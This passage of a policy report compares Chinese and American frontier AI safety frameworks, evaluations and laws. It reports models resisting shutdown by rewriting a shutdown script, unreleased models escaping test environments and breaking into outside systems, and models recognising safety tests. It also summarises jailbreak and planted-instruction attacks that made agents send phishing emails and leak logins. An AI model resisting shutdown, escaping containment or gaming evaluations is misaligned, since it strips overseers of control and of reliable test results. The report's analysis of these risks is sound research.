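Many more Chinese companies signed the December 2024 pledge on *anquan*, organised through China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and cannot do, and study frontier risks. These promises overlap a good deal with the Seoul text, but the companies did not promise to set thresholds or to hold back a model that crossed one. A company could therefore keep every promise and still release a model it knew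 to be dangerous.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris, helping to build an international industry consensus that could lead informally to common rules. A shared text would have made it easier to ask every company where its thresholds are. Most Chinese developers instead stayed with the domestic pledge, which doesn't give outsiders any thresholds to check.

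Some Chinese companies may have done more than they promised. In September 2025, the *South China Morning Post* reported that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for frontier risks, according to Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek published neither the scope nor the results of the evaluations. Chang and Hsiao link the secrecy to the Chinese authorities' caution, which encourages companies to keep information about AI risks confidential.

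In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It gives developers a method for finding the most serious risks and supplies the missing thresholds. "Red lines" are levels of danger that developers should not cross, and "yellow lines" below them serve as early warnings. The laboratory also applied the method to existing models, and Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the results in February 2026 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

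Neither organisation can make a company follow the framework, but it gained practical importance when DeepSeek based its own red lines on version 2.0. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), DeepSeek's policy adopts the framework's five kinds of red line in four areas of risk. DeepSeek defines each risk by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible.

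A model that can guide someone through making a dangerous virus is less of a threat on a hosted service that checks users and blocks such requests than as a file anyone can download. How dangerous it is also depends on whether any group with the intention and the laboratory skills could get hold of it. A test score measures only the model's ability, so it can't show on its own that a release would cross a red line.

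### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, its term for frontier risk. The news site 观察者网 noticed the next day that the document was gone from the company's website, and described its contents from copies that users had saved. DeepSeek may be correcting the text or may have reconsidered publishing it. Either way, the removal makes it harder to hold the company to its promises.

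The policy covers four risks:

- **Cyberattack:** the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological harm:** it could make such weapons easier to design, obtain, release or spread.
- **Harmful manipulation:** it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway the people who make major decisions.
- **Loss of control:** it could drift from its intended goals and escape human control, for instance by copying or improving itself.

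For each risk, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger to an acceptable level. It treats a model that can deceive people differently from one that also tends to, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

DeepSeek can offer a model as a hosted service, through its website or a connection for other companies' software, or it can publish the weights. It approves the two separately because the filters it runs on its own servers don't come with a download. Before publishing any model's weights, it therefore tests the model without those filters in all four areas.

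The filters can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) cites an evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. A company that tested only its hosted service would see the lower rate, even though people who download the model run it without those safeguards.

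DeepSeek sorts each model into one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
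| L3 | At or above the frontier models | Red-line analysis showing a margin of safety that the company has recorded internally, and committee approval |

The frontier models in this comparison are the leading closed ones. For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prefer safeguards that still work after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data probably qualifies, unlike a filter on DeepSeek's servers, though a skilled user might put some of the material back with further training.

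DeepSeek also estimates how likely and severe each harm is, and notes the uncertainty. It records both how much the release would add to existing danger and how much it would contribute cumulatively. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company will not go ahead. Its options include pausing the release, switching to another version or removing a dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

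An ethics committee oversees all this. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. It also reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases.

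That separation resembles the independent safety unit that the IAEA's advisers recommended for large nuclear organisations. The committee is less independent, because some of its members come from the teams that build and sell the models. Their membership helps because they know the models best and a decision they helped make is more likely to be followed. But outsiders are not guaranteed a seat, a weakness that OpenAI's framework shares.

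DeepSeek also promised to publish a model card with every release, stating which risks it evaluated, summarising the results, including those of outside evaluators, and explaining why it decided to release the model. This would fill much of the gap that the Future of Life Institute found in DeepSeek's earlier disclosures. But according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek did not promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. It also relies on expert judgment and sets no fixed numerical limits. For an L3 model, readers would learn that a margin exists but might not learn how large it is or how the company measured it.

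After DeepSeek releases a model's weights, it has few safeguards left. It will follow public reports and research about the model and take complaints. It also counts as safeguards any licences and terms of use that cover the four risks. But it releases most of its models under the MIT licence, which allows use for almost any purpose. Separate terms could forbid misuse, but they would hardly deter someone planning a cyberattack.

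### A worked example, and why the tiers move

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with an unremarkable overall ranking may still be among the best at one dangerous task, which an average across risk areas would hide.

Suppose DeepSeek scores a new model from 0 to 100 in each area. These numbers are invented, and DeepSeek's real comparison also involves judgment. In biology, the new model scores 40 and the strongest open-weight model scores 55, so the new model is L1. In cyberattack, the new model scores 60, which is above the strongest open-weight model's 50 but below the best closed model's 80, so it is L2.

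If biology were the only concern, DeepSeek could publish the weights after its usual assessment. Because of the cyber result, it must also carry out a red-line analysis, apply strict safeguards, consider releasing the model in stages and get the committee's approval. The strictest tier applies to the whole model because the company can't withhold only the hacking capabilities when it publishes the weights. It could still offer the model as a hosted service while it worked on the weights, as long as the model passed the separate assessment for that channel. It could also train and publish a version with weaker hacking skills.

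If a rival then publishes an open model that scores 65 in cyberattack, DeepSeek's unchanged model drops to L1, because its score of 60 is now below that of the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can then release it after the usual assessment.

The L3 boundary moves the same way. A model that scores 80 is L3 while the best closed model also scores 80, but becomes L2 once an American company releases one that scores 90. DeepSeek's own releases shift the tiers too. If it publishes the model that scores 60 before the rival publishes anything, its next model can score 59 and count as L1.

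This could soon matter, because MiniMax plans to publish the weights of M4. If those weights include the abilities that MiniMax restricted in the public version, M4 may be much stronger at cyberattack than any current open-weight model, and DeepSeek could then release more capable models as L1.

One reasonable argument for such a design is that an attacker who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one, so holding the weaker one back protects few people and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. But this is true only if the stronger model was safe to release, or at least if the damage is already done. A weaker model may also still help an attacker if it is cheaper to run or better in a language the attacker speaks. And if several developers each release a model slightly stronger than the last open one, the total increase may be large. DeepSeek's promise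 to record cumulative contributions addresses this problem in principle, but under the tiers, a model at L1 does not need a red-line analysis.

The American clauses also make caution depend on competitors. OpenAI may lower its requirements after a rival's release, but it promised to announce and explain the change. DeepSeek's tiers, by contrast, adjust automatically. The company doesn't have to announce that a model has moved from L2 to L1, and an outsider would have to know both scores to notice.

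DeepSeek's rule is firmer in another respect. A rival's release changes which models need a red-line analysis, but not the red lines themselves, as long as DeepSeek applies them as written. An L3 model without a sufficient margin stays closed even if a competitor publishes something similar, unless even stronger models move it down a tier. Anthropic's promise to delay has no comparable fixed limit, since it applies only while the company considers itself in the lead.

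For now, the strictest tier, L3, will probably affect DeepSeek less often than it would affect an American company under the same rules. DeepSeek's models were well behind the best closed ones in October 2026, although a specialised skill could still reach L3. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would almost always have models at L3, but they keep the weights of these models closed anyway, so the hardest question in DeepSeek's policy hardly arises for them.

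### What the companies have done

The American companies have recently stopped or postponed some training, although the promises to do so in their frameworks had become weaker.

OpenAI paused first. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 杨, researchers took about a week to discover what had happened. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had monitoring tools that could detect what a model was trying to do, but had not used them in this evaluation because it had underestimated the model.

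In August, OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some of this work had resumed, but the company's largest planned run remained on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described the company shifting resources towards safety at the same time.

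OpenAI also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It aimed for an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Giving up computing power that could have gone to products or research is better evidence of the company's priorities than a general commitment to safety. Pachocki said some of the new protections went beyond what the Preparedness Framework required.

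刘 cites commentators who wondered whether "safety" might become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly, and others who suspected the pause was marketing. People outside OpenAI could not easily rule out either explanation. The company had launched Astra by 11 September, less than a month after announcing the pause. OpenAI's framework permits a release with sufficient safeguards, so the launch does not show that the company broke it, but OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were sufficient.

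A different model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the model had found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, and OpenAI's kill switch failed. The August measures had therefore not been enough, but OpenAI did pause training again and publish an incident report.

At a staff meeting between these events, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Resignations and public warnings from former researchers had increased the pressure on the company. A coordinated pause would address the companies' objection to stopping alone, but each company would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

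On 18 November, OpenAI published an account of how it manages risk from training to release, and said that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, possibly referring to the earlier pauses. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to gain time for better safeguards, according to 刘's December article. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI systems' contribution to developing their successors.

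Anthropic announced a delay nine months after dropping its promise to pause. The decision may fit its new policy, since the company was arguably in the lead, or it may have had little to do with it. The delay of about two months is much shorter than the open-ended pause in its original policy. Since Anthropic had not yet started the run, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to safety and how much to ordinary preparation.

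Chinese developers have mostly acted when releasing models. Some, including Alibaba and Tencent, have announced measures to reduce their models' hacking ability. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's evaluation before publishing its policy, which suggests that it had already begun some of the work. The policy commits DeepSeek to assess models during training as well as before release. But its promise concerns what it will publish, and it has not said under what conditions it would stop training a model. A rule about releasing weights would not have prevented the summer's incidents at OpenAI, because they happened before release.

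## Do Chinese and American models differ in safety tests?

In most published comparisons, the leading American models refuse dangerous requests more often than Chinese models do and are harder for attackers to manipulate. The gap has narrowed on some tests since 2025, and Chinese models vary widely. Part of the gap exists because testers have often compared American models behind their developers' filters with Chinese models that had no filters.

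Such a filter is a system-level safeguard, a separate program on the developer's servers that screens requests or answers. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which is a model-level safeguard. People who download a model's weights get the trained refusals but not the filters.

### CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

The best-known figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, summarises a comparison of three DeepSeek models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, still did far worse than the American ones.

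CAISI tested how easily an attacker could hijack AI agents, which carry out tasks such as managing someone's email, by planting instructions in the material the agents read. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The test measures how vulnerable agents are to attacks on their users, not how readily a model helps criminals. Twelve times as likely could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%. A company deciding whether to use the model would want to know which, but NIST's summary doesn't give the underlying rates.

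CAISI separately tested how models respond to malicious users. With a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. R1-0528's answers seem to have been detailed enough to be useful. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers on subjects such as phishing and malware in 95 to 100% of tests with public jailbreaks, while American models complied in 5 to 12%.

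CAISI had an interest in the results. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, later cited five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models when it argued for action against China's developers. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so sceptics can run similar tests, and a slightly unfair choice of questions could not explain a gap of 86 percentage points.

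CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This reflects what the two governments want more than how careful DeepSeek is, because CAISI's test is close to the reverse of China's content-security test. A model that answers questions about Taiwan the way Chinese regulators want will probably score worse on CAISI's test.

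### What changed in 2026

In a 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that the best American models were roughly eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, covers a model that was probably the most capable open-weight one when Z.ai released it in June. GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older.

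GLM-5.2 was much harder to hijack than people might have expected from DeepSeek's 2025 results. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models did.

The results on refusals were mixed. CAISI made 30 clearly malicious or unauthorised requests for hacking help, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But the model never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

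The biology result seems more worrying than the exploit result, because security engineers regularly write exploits to show that a flaw needs fixing. A model that refuses all such work is of little use to them. But an attacker who doesn't say what the exploit is for can use the same help.

CAISI's 2026 results show that a Chinese developer can release an open model that resists many known attacks. Because Z.ai and DeepSeek are different companies, this doesn't mean that Chinese models in general have caught up. CAISI's praise is more credible than the same praise from Z.ai would be, because it comes from a government that wants American AI to lead.

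GLM-5.2 did worse in other tests. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (biology that can serve both medicine and weapons) in its evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark. GLM-5.2 also refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks. The model may therefore refuse mainly when users openly state bad intentions, and much less often when they request dangerous work without stating any.

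F5, a company that sells security products, publishes an index of how well models resist jailbreaks and planted instructions. In July 2026 it gave GLM-5.2 a score of 47, far below two other open Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 81 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 at 74. Claude Sonnet 5 led with 93, so Qwen3.5 was much closer to the best American model than to GLM-5.2. F5 concluded that a model's provider is not a reliable guide to its resistance. F5 benefits if customers worry about AI models, but that gives it no obvious reason to favor Alibaba.

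F5's low score for GLM-5.2 is hard to reconcile with CAISI's finding that the model was potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models, including models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. F5 may have used attacks that happen to work better on GLM-5.2. A buyer who read only one of the two evaluations could misjudge the model's safety.

### Lower capability and weaker safeguards

The best Chinese models are less capable of causing harm than the best American ones, which is one clear advantage in these tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI in testing Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11.

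Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web code, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

Even one success in ten matters, because an attacker can try again. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. But the simulated network in the test had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attack.

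Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the evaluation shows that Kimi K3 would help with hacking but not how often the public versions of the American models would have done the same. Moonshot may have acted since then. An October issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, carried an item on Kimi curbing cyber offence.

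A model's danger depends on both its capability and its safeguards. A weak model that answers every harmful request may be less dangerous than a highly capable one that answers one in twenty, depending on what those answers contain. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, has tried to quantify this combined risk.

### Concordia AI's risk index

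Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. The platform covers risks from hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control in models from 15 developers in China, the United States and elsewhere. It gives each model a capability score for dangerous knowledge and skills, and a safety score for behavior such as refusing harmful requests and answering honestly. A risk index combines the two scores, rising with capability and falling with safety.

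A single risk index makes trends easy to follow, but it can hide the reason for them. If a Chinese model has a lower index than an American one, its developer may have trained it to refuse more, or it may just be worse at biology. In the second case, its risk will rise as it becomes more capable unless its safeguards improve too. Concordia AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had far higher capability scores than other models but about the same safety scores.

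In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI found that the highest risk index on record had risen in all four areas over the previous year. The increase was 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for hacking and 17% for chemistry.

Concordia AI described trends by model family, which allows a rough split by country. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude kept low risk scores in every area. Scores for the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax peaked early in hacking, biology and chemistry, then declined. The sharpest increases were in loss of control for the American family Grok, from xAI, and in biology for the Chinese family Hunyuan, from Tencent. As in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI did well and xAI did not, so an American average would hide considerable differences between developers.

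GPT and Claude were also the only families that consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. Weak safeguards were common in the other families. Only 15% of all models refused more than four-fifths of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused less than a fifth. Weaknesses this common are unlikely to be confined to one country's developers.

A Beijing organisation that advises companies on safety has reasons to stay on good terms with Chinese developers, so its finding that two American model families were consistently the safest is more convincing. The declines in risk it reported at DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax are less certain for the same reason, though they are consistent with the improvement that CAISI later found at Z.ai.

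In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the platform could explain some of that rise. Concordia AI did not attribute either trend to one country in its announcements.

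The split between misuse and loss of control makes sense because a developer can train a model on thousands of harmful requests and measure whether it refuses more of them. Constructing realistic situations in which a model might resist correction is much harder, as is knowing whether training has fixed the cause. Developers in both countries have run into this problem. OpenAI in July 2026 and MiniMax in December each described a model that had escaped its test environment.

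### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk analysis

Shanghai AI Laboratory found little sign of a national divide in its tests of 18 models, published in July 2025. Eight of the models were Chinese, nine American and one French. The laboratory placed each model in a green, yellow or red zone for each kind of risk. Models in the green zone were acceptable for routine use with monitoring, while those in the yellow zone needed stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model was in the red zone, its developer was supposed to suspend development or release until it had reduced the risk.

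No model reached the red zone. All were green for hacking and uncontrolled AI research, while most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most were also yellow for biology and chemistry. For self-replication and strategic deception, most models were green, and the several that were yellow were reasoning models.

The zones are broad, so two models in the yellow zone can still differ a great deal. The selection also mixed frontier models with smaller ones from Alibaba and Meta, which have seven or eight billion parameters and can run on a good home computer. A state-backed laboratory might also hesitate to tell a Chinese company to suspend development, but any such bias would have benefited the American models too, since none of them reached red either.

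The researchers also warned that safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion between agents were gradually falling in newer models. In the laboratory's February 2026 update, Liu and colleagues tested 13 more recent models, eight Chinese and five American. They found that newer reasoning models were considerably better at changing opinions than earlier generations. In hacking tests, models solved easy and medium challenges but failed those requiring long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. Reminding an agent to behave safely gave only superficial protection against bad habits it had learned from its own experience.

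### Hosted models and bare weights

The biggest difficulty in comparing the two countries' models is that most of the leading American models are closed and many Chinese ones are open. Of the 13 models in Shanghai AI Laboratory's update, seven had open weights, and six of those were Chinese. Four of the six closed models were American. If the Chinese models behave worse in a test, the reason may be that more of them are open.

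CAISI's safeguard tests combined the two differences. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding filters, but it tested the Claude and GPT models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's hosted service might have given different results. The 2025 evaluation had a similar problem. TechRepublic reported that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights, but this can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have never released the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4.

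CAISI's way of testing makes sense for models that people run themselves. Someone planning a cyberattack will choose the model that is easiest to misuse, and a filter in Beijing won't stop a person running GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. Businesses that host the model themselves also run it without that filter.

The method works less well for judging how carefully a developer trains its models or how safe its ordinary customers are. For those purposes, evaluators should compare hosted services with each other and open models with each other. OpenAI's gpt-oss would have been a natural comparison for DeepSeek's models in 2025, but NIST's summary gives one jailbreak figure for all the American reference models.

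In November 2026, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* measured how much the filters matter for one Chinese model. It tested DeepSeek's August model with and without them, and compared it with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's April predecessor. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but the two agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. Concordia AI may still want DeepSeek's business in future.

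Attackers who adapted their jailbreaks to DeepSeek's model lowered its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With filters on, the model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the study, though this result is less favourable to DeepSeek if those models ran without filters of their own.

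Filters could thus account for much of a gap between a hosted American model and a Chinese one run without them, but probably not all of the gap in 2025. Concordia AI and CAISI used different models, attacks and scales, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but even a gain of 47 points would leave 39 of the 86 points between 94% and 8%.

Concordia AI also found that the model was less capable of causing harm than the best open-weight model in all five areas it tested. For instance, the model could help a person find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. This would probably put it in L1, the tier with the lightest conditions, under the policy DeepSeek published a week later. Yet the model lost most of its protection under a determined attack, and Concordia AI warned that low capability does not guarantee low risk once people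 use a model.

Because users can train the refusals out of an open model, CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The same caveat applies to tests of American open models such as gpt-oss and Google's Gemma.

### Language, age and models that recognise a test

The same model can behave very differently in different languages. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it found heavy censorship in Chinese, at rates similar to R1-0528's, but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. The finding concerns politically sensitive answers, and a model might be more consistent about weapons. But an evaluator who tests refusals only in English can't assume that a model, Chinese or American, will refuse the same requests in Chinese.

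A model's age matters because both abilities and safeguards change quickly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models advancing from apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025. Comparing a new American model with a Chinese one from six months earlier can therefore exaggerate the difference between their developers. Newer models are not always safer, though. CAISI considered DeepSeek's R1-0528 more secure than V3.1, which came out later. By contrast, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro became substantially safer between April and August 2026. Z.ai has replaced GLM-5.2 since CAISI tested it, so even the July results describe an old model.

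Models' ability to recognise tests may be the hardest problem to correct for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries backed, warns that models are learning to tell safety evaluations from real use (summarised in Fattahi, 2026). A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would for an ordinary user. It may also treat an artificial scenario as a puzzle and do something it would not do in real use.

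DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes rewrote its own shutdown script in a shutdown test, but Concordia AI saw frequent signs that the model recognised the test and urged caution in interpreting the result. The model could do this more or less often in ordinary use. It is plausible that American models recognise tests more often because they are more capable. If so, a comparison between the two countries could be off by an unknown amount in either direction.

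## How do the two countries' laws shape what developers do?

A company launching a general-purpose chatbot built on its own frontier model would have very different legal duties in Hangzhou and in San Francisco. A Chinese company has to test a public chatbot in a prescribed way and register it with the state before launch. An American company can launch without registering, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

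### Launching in Hangzhou

A company offering generative AI in China would start with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. In practice, this requirement applies to almost any general-purpose chatbot.

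The company would base its assessment on the content-security standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The compliance site Tech Jack Solutions classes the standard as recommended, not mandatory. Still, the company could hardly ignore it, because it was written to support filing. An earlier version, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required providers to submit a report on their assessment when they filed.

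The standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk. Each total in the last column is the number of risks in the group multiplied by the minimum per risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, gender, age, occupation | 450 |
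| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can distribute the other 870 of the required 2,000 questions as it likes.

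To pass, a chatbot must produce a sample in which at least 90% of the answers contain none of the 31 risks. Assessors apply this threshold twice, once with people judging the answers to at least 1,000 questions and once with software.

Two more question banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the chatbot refuses to answer. In a sample of at least 300 questions from each bank, it must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second. The second bank covers China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. The company therefore has to train its chatbot to discuss politics acceptably, because a chatbot that avoided the subject altogether would fail.

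The standard also covers training data. If more than 5% of a sample from a website or dataset is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

These numbers are precise, but the company may be able to make the test easier by choosing mild questions for its own bank, unless the regulator supplies others. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also doubted that regulators could enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

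Once the chatbot is running, the company must label its output. A mandatory standard sets the format for visible labels and for hidden ones in a file's metadata. A newer regulation also applies if the chatbot offers continuous emotional companionship. The regulation bans virtual partners for minors and requires providers to intervene in high-risk situations, such as when a user is thinking of suicide, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). A draft had required a human to take over the conversation, but the final text requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact.

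Regulators can punish violations of the 2023 measures under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws provide no penalty, regulators can warn the company, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### Launching in San Francisco

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, would fully cover the company if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. The company would then have to publish a safety framework and follow it. It would not face an official question bank or a pass mark in California.

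SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines roughly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, an AI model must have helped with weapons of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control. This definition is close to what researchers mean by frontier risk. The law has no rules on what a chatbot may say about politics.

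The company would also have to publish a report when it launched the model and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If someone's life were in immediate danger, it would have 24 hours to alert the authorities. If it made a significant change to its framework, it would have 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. Outsiders would then have at least part of the record they need to judge whether the change improved or weakened the framework.

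Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face the penalty. Violations can include a company breaking its own framework. Before 2026, a company that did so risked mainly embarrassment. The penalty gives companies more reason to keep their existing promises, but also a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training the month after SB 53 took effect. It cited competition, and the timing may be a coincidence.

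A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing lax thresholds and keeping to them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that companies still decide which models are dangerous. Under the proposal, federal agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities, and independent examiners would work inside the companies.

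New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee them. Illinois lawmakers have also addressed the subject in SB 315.

American companies also face lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. Chinese regulators addressed the same danger by setting rules for companion chatbots in advance, while in the United States much depends on what a court decides after someone has died. Liability gives a developer a strong reason to prevent harm, but it may also discourage it from disclosing risks, because a plaintiff could use a published warning as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

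### Federal action since June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the US federal government mostly tried to limit regulation. Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed Standard AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* reports that the administration called for a "light touch" and repeatedly tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws.

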